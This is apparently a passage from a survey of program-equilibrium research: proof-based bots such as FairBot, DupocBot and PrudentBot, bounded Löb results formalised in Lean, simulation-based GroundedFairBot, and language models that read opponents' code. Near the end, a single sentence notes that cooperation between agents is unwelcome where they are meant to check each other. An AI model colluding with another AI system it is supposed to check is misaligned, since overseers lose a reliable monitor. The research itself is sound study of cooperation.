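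Unlike DupocBot, CupodBot can be exploited. If its proofs are limited to ten characters, it can't prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets a payoff of 0. If the limit is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

When the limit is large, the bounded theorem makes cooperation self-fulfilling between two DupocBots, which get 2 each, and defection self-fulfilling between two CupodBots, which get 1 each.

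DupocBots can cooperate without being certain of each other's moves. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. Two copies of this version both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 80% if q is 90%.

They also suggest that an organisation about to reveal its inner workings should first adopt a policy like DupocBot's, since two organisations with CupodBot's policy might reason their way into conflict. This is only an analogy. The theorem applies to reasoners that can represent their own chains of reasoning and the effort these take, and it is unclear how closely an organisation fits that description.

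Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated. Symmetry alone does not prove this, although the two programs look like mirror images, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the system that checks the proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by designing a system in which the swap works. They added two symbols to PA, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length.

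DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. The two searches are symmetric, so either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This result holds at every limit k, but only for this proof system. The argument does not carry over directly to a system that fixes cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

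### What the computer checked

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a proof-checking language. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks every step regardless of who wrote it, but readers still have to trust ten basic definitions and an existing library of mathematical logic.

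About 96,000 of the lines are devoted to proving that the system can check its own proofs with a limited increase in length. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the check is at most a constant factor longer than the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for the bounded theorem. The cooperation of two DupocBots is now a theorem about a fully specified system and no longer depends on the earlier assumption.

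They also corrected an error by Critch and colleagues, who had said that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and it in fact defects against every program if its limit is large enough. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional, because a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, and the bounded theorem then implies that the proof exists.

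Duclaux and colleagues considered the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself. They determined the outcomes of 69. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed.

Checking every possible proof of up to k symbols would show that a search failed, but writing out that check might take far more than k symbols. Sometimes no proof within the limit exists. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So it defects, but no proof of k symbols or fewer shows this.

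The nine undecided pairings all involve a related question about consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can prove Con(n) for each n, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether it can do so in about n symbols.

The same question affects PrudentBot. Before a bounded PrudentBot will cooperate with DupocBot, it has to prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which DupocBot does because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. The original PrudentBot could use the stronger system PA+1 for this, but the bounded version has only one system and one limit, k, for both of its tests. PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies if the proof fits within the limit, and defects against both if it doesn't. It defects against CooperateBot in either case. A much larger limit for the DefectBot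 test might solve the problem, but the version that Duclaux and colleagues analysed does not have one.

### The cost of searching

The simplest way to look for a proof is to try every string of characters in alphabetical order. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The sample code by Critch and colleagues uses 100 different characters, which gives 10²⁰ strings of ten characters. Ten characters are too few even to prove that DefectBot defects.

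The programs don't have to search in this order. Critch and colleagues note that if both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they will finish in a fraction of a second. But programmers who supply that proof in advance need to know a good deal about the other program, which brings back some of the prior coordination that FairBot was meant to avoid. Critch and colleagues conjecture that existing proof software could make two DupocBots cooperate on an ordinary computer, and ask how different the two programs could be before this stopped working.

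Duclaux and colleagues proved what the outcomes of the searches would be rather than running them, which they considered impractical. For two DupocBots, they proved that a sufficient limit exists but did not calculate it. Levine lists the size of this limit as an open problem and proposes starting by finding the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate, using a weak formal system.

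## What has later research replaced or extended?

Two programs that always simulate each other never halt, so FairBot searches for proofs instead. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found that simulation also works if each program has a small chance of acting without simulating its opponent.

### Simulation with a chance of stopping

Oesterheld's program, GroundedFairBot, doesn't use proofs. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise it runs the opponent's program against GroundedFairBot and copies the opponent's action.

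Suppose both players submit GroundedFairBot with ε = 0.05. Row's program has a 1 in 20 chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs Column's program, which likewise either cooperates immediately or runs Row's, and so on. Each run has a 1 in 20 chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε = 20 runs. The last program cooperates and each earlier program copies the move of the one it ran, so two GroundedFairBots always cooperate.

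Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The same method produces programs for a single game from other repeated-game strategies that react only to the opponent's last move. Each program inherits properties of its strategy, such as how much an opponent can exploit it.

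To see why two GroundedFairBots are an equilibrium, note that with the payoffs used here each player gets 1, minus 1 for cooperating, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates. Suppose a program cooperates with GroundedFairBot with probability p. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the other program's average payoff is

> 1 − p + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below one half, the opponent's expected payoff rises with p, its probability of cooperating, so its best reply is to always cooperate and get 2. DefectBot has p = 0 and gets 1 + 2ε, which is 1.1 when ε is 0.05.

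MIRI's theoretical research also moved away from proofs, towards agents that predict each other's behaviour with probabilities. According to the forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, this removed some difficulties that Löb's theorem had caused but lost the cooperation the theorem had made possible. One substitute, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability that is a small amount, ε, higher than it expects of its opponent. The post notes that NicerBot is not a best response to itself, because an opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε still gets full cooperation from NicerBot and so earns 2 + ε instead of 2. GroundedFairBot avoids this problem because it cooperates less whenever its opponent does.

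### Proof or simulation?

FairBot is safer against defectors. With ε = 0.05, GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot one time in 20 and averages 0.95, while FairBot gets 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. With ε = 0.01, DefectBot averages only 1.02 against GroundedFairBot, but when two GroundedFairBots play, each needs an average of 100 runs.

In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) put it to Oesterheld that this back-and-forth is wasteful, since the proof that two FairBots cooperate is the same length however cautious they are. Oesterheld broadly agreed, but suggested that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the runs. Even though the proof's length is fixed, finding it by a blind search through every possible proof takes far more computation than twenty runs of a short program.

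The main argument for simulation is that it can handle opponents that are hard to reason about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that a program can run a large neural network without understanding it, while proving anything about the network's output may be impossible. Filan defends the proof-based work by treating proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about another agent. On this view, FairBot models agents that know each other well, and the hope is that something like Löb's theorem holds for their beliefs too, though Filan did not know whether it does.

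GroundedFairBot simulates its opponent, so it loops forever if the opponent does, except when it cooperates without running the simulation. A FairBot with a limit on proof length instead stops searching for a proof and defects. Cooper and colleagues therefore restrict the programs they consider so that none can gain by running forever.

Simulation is easier to follow than Löb's theorem because it requires only seeing that the chain must end. Levine reports that proponents of simulation also consider it more robust and "less mind-bending".

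Like FairBot, GroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld was not sure this is a mistake, because a player might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each later program checks how its opponent treats the previous one. An opponent that exploits CooperateBot would then lose the cooperation of the second program. Oesterheld also thought the behavior would be hard to fix. Filan suggested a program that simulates how its opponent would respond to cooperation and to defection, but this would start two simulations at each step, turning the chain of simulations into a branching tree.

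### More players and more outcomes

The same branching occurs in a three-player game if each program runs both of the others. With ε = 0.05, Cooper and colleagues' formula gives only about a 5% chance that the process ever ends.

In their solution, each program computes its "time step" from a list of random numbers by counting how many come before the first number below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs at every earlier time step by giving them the same list with some of the first numbers removed. Simulated programs are always at an earlier step than the program that runs them, so the process ends. The program can respond to everything that happened in the simulated rounds, not only to the last move. If it repeats identical simulations, its average running time is infinite when ε is small. Storing the results makes the average finite, and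 it grows only as a power of 1/ε.

The outcomes such programs can sustain depend on whether they share their random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that do can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit that player to. This is close to Tennenholtz's result, but the programs don't have to compare texts. The players still have to settle on one of the many possible outcomes, and in the theorem, all their programs use the same ε.

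Some of these outcomes cannot be achieved without shared random numbers. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects can get 14. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a fair split and everyone gets 9. Two pirates can therefore use lawyers to punish the third, but only if both hire one at the same time. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three times in four, using a random number that is the same in every simulation the others run. Each of the others detects the defection three times in four, but independently, so both hire lawyers only nine times in 16. The first pirate averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

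Cooper and colleagues also show that, under a mild condition on halting, programs that use their opponents' code only by running it cannot make full cooperation an equilibrium here. Simulation without shared randomness therefore cannot match Tennenholtz's result in general.

This limit does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooper and colleagues prove that shared randomness is unnecessary when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. The payoffs used here have this form, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Simulating programs can therefore sustain any outcome that gives both players more than 1 and that they could reach with independent strategies.

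### Do different kinds of program cooperate?

If robust programs need no prior coordination, two players should be able to choose different ones and still cooperate. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, tested this for FairBot, PrudentBot, GroundedFairBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC, introduced by Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". With one change to PrudentBot, every pair of these programs cooperates and forms a program equilibrium when ε is at most one half, for the payoffs used here. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four.

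The proof for FairBot and GroundedFairBot is short. Let P be "GroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does GroundedFairBot, whether it acts outright or copies FairBot's move.
3. Together these give □P → P, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and both programs cooperate.

The original PrudentBot defects against GroundedFairBot because GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so the two programs cooperate if θ is no more than 1 − ε. If one programmer chooses ε = 0.05 and another chooses θ = 0.99, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.1, while GroundedFairBot gets 0.95. The programmers therefore still need to agree in advance on the rough sizes of ε and θ, but not on the text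 of a program.

The note does not consider limits on proof length, and it is unknown whether PrudentBot cooperates even with its own copies under such limits. The note's four programs also come from a small group of researchers who knew one another's work, so their compatibility is weaker evidence than it would be for programs written by strangers. There is also no agreed definition of robustness to test them against. Oesterheld told Filan that "robust" is an intuitive label, and that a game theorist who visited the poster for Oesterheld's paper with Cooper and Conitzer found it strange that nobody had formalised the idea.

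Tournament entrants have often relied on much cruder methods. Filan took part in a tournament for short JavaScript programs with a time limit, where many entries searched the opponent's code for text saying it would cooperate. Oesterheld recalled that the winner of an earlier tournament had contained similar reassuring text and defected anyway.

### When programs see less than the source code

All these results assume that each program sees the other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues replace the code with a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, but it may be impossible to identify the program from the belief.

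A program in this model has a caution level between 0 and 1. It cooperates if it assigns at least that much total probability to opponents it would cooperate with. Suppose a version of FairBot believes its opponent is a FairBot with probability 60% and DefectBot with probability 40%. It cooperates if its caution level is 0.5 and defects if it is 0.8. If the opponent is in fact DefectBot, the less cautious program is exploited, so FairBot's guarantee no longer holds.

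Partial information about an opponent's program is useful only if it reveals something about the program's behaviour. Leaving aside randomised choices of program, Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent sees. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. They give the example of black-box testing, which cannot deter defection on inputs that are recognisably not part of the test.

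Duclaux and colleagues' experiments used the same eight programs as their simulations with full transparency. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, so cooperating gave the other player 3 points instead of 2. Transparency was the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removed, and it varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. One kind of signal reflected how similarly two programs behaved, and the other reflected how similar their code was. For each of nine caution levels, they calculated the equilibria and ran the population simulations again.

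At each caution level, full cooperation appeared at a sharp transparency threshold. With caution at 0.8 and signals about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

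Of these few programs, FairBot was the only one that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium under full transparency. Both players chose it with probability at least 1/9 in each of these equilibria.

The exact thresholds probably have little meaning outside the experiment, since identifying an opponent from a list of eight is much easier than identifying one among all possible programs. They also depend on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes are unknown. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

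*Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, presents an earlier model in which programs see even less of each other. Each program sees only one number, which measures how similar the two programs are, and uses it to choose its probability of cooperating.

### Language models that read code

Language models offer another way to use an opponent's source code, because they can often predict what a program does without running it or proving anything about it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, gave a model the code of one player's strategy and asked it to write the best reply as a program. They ran the new program, returned its errors and scores to the model for revision, and then did the same for the other player. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source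 Games* (2025) as the first work to use language models this way.

Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model since overtaken by much stronger ones, on three games in which two players choose from three actions each and always receive the same payoff. The players quickly found the best outcome in all three, even where a mismatch carried a heavy penalty. In a harder task, two agents had to move around a grid and collect food together. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average was unstable and fell in the later rounds.

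Neither task involves the problem that FairBot solves. In one, both players always get the same payoff, so the best outcome is already a Nash equilibrium and neither player is tempted to defect. The other, the foraging task, is also fully cooperative. The language model read code while writing the programs, but the programs didn't read each other's code. The experiments show that a model can write a good partner for a program it has read, but not that such programs would cooperate when their interests conflict.

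### The paper's place in cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can reach good outcomes with each other and with people. LaVictoire and colleagues influenced it most clearly through later work that builds directly on their programs. Critch adapted the FairBot argument to proofs of limited length, Duclaux and colleagues checked the result by computer, and Oesterheld used both FairBot and PrudentBot to test compatibility.

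Other papers mainly cite the work as background. Cooper and colleagues mention proof-based programs to explain why they prefer simulation. Lin and colleagues describe FairBot and Löb's theorem at some length, but their method doesn't use proofs.

Levine's September 2026 survey gives it a more prominent place, introducing cooperation between AI systems with the theorem that two FairBots cooperate. Levine calls the theorem a proof of concept and thinks program games will be a natural model as AI agents begin to do business with each other. Cooper and colleagues cite Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) when they argue that standard concepts such as Nash equilibrium may be less relevant to AI agents that can read each other's code, because game theorists developed those concepts without such transparency in mind.

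Cooperation between agents is unwelcome, however, where they are meant to check each other.

Few programs that deal with each other today are transparent to each other. Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms have good reason to hide their algorithms, since one firm's gain is usually another's loss. In auctions, only the auctioneer publishes its rules. Oesterheld's more promising example is a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities, and publishes the code so that the others can make their own donations depend on it.
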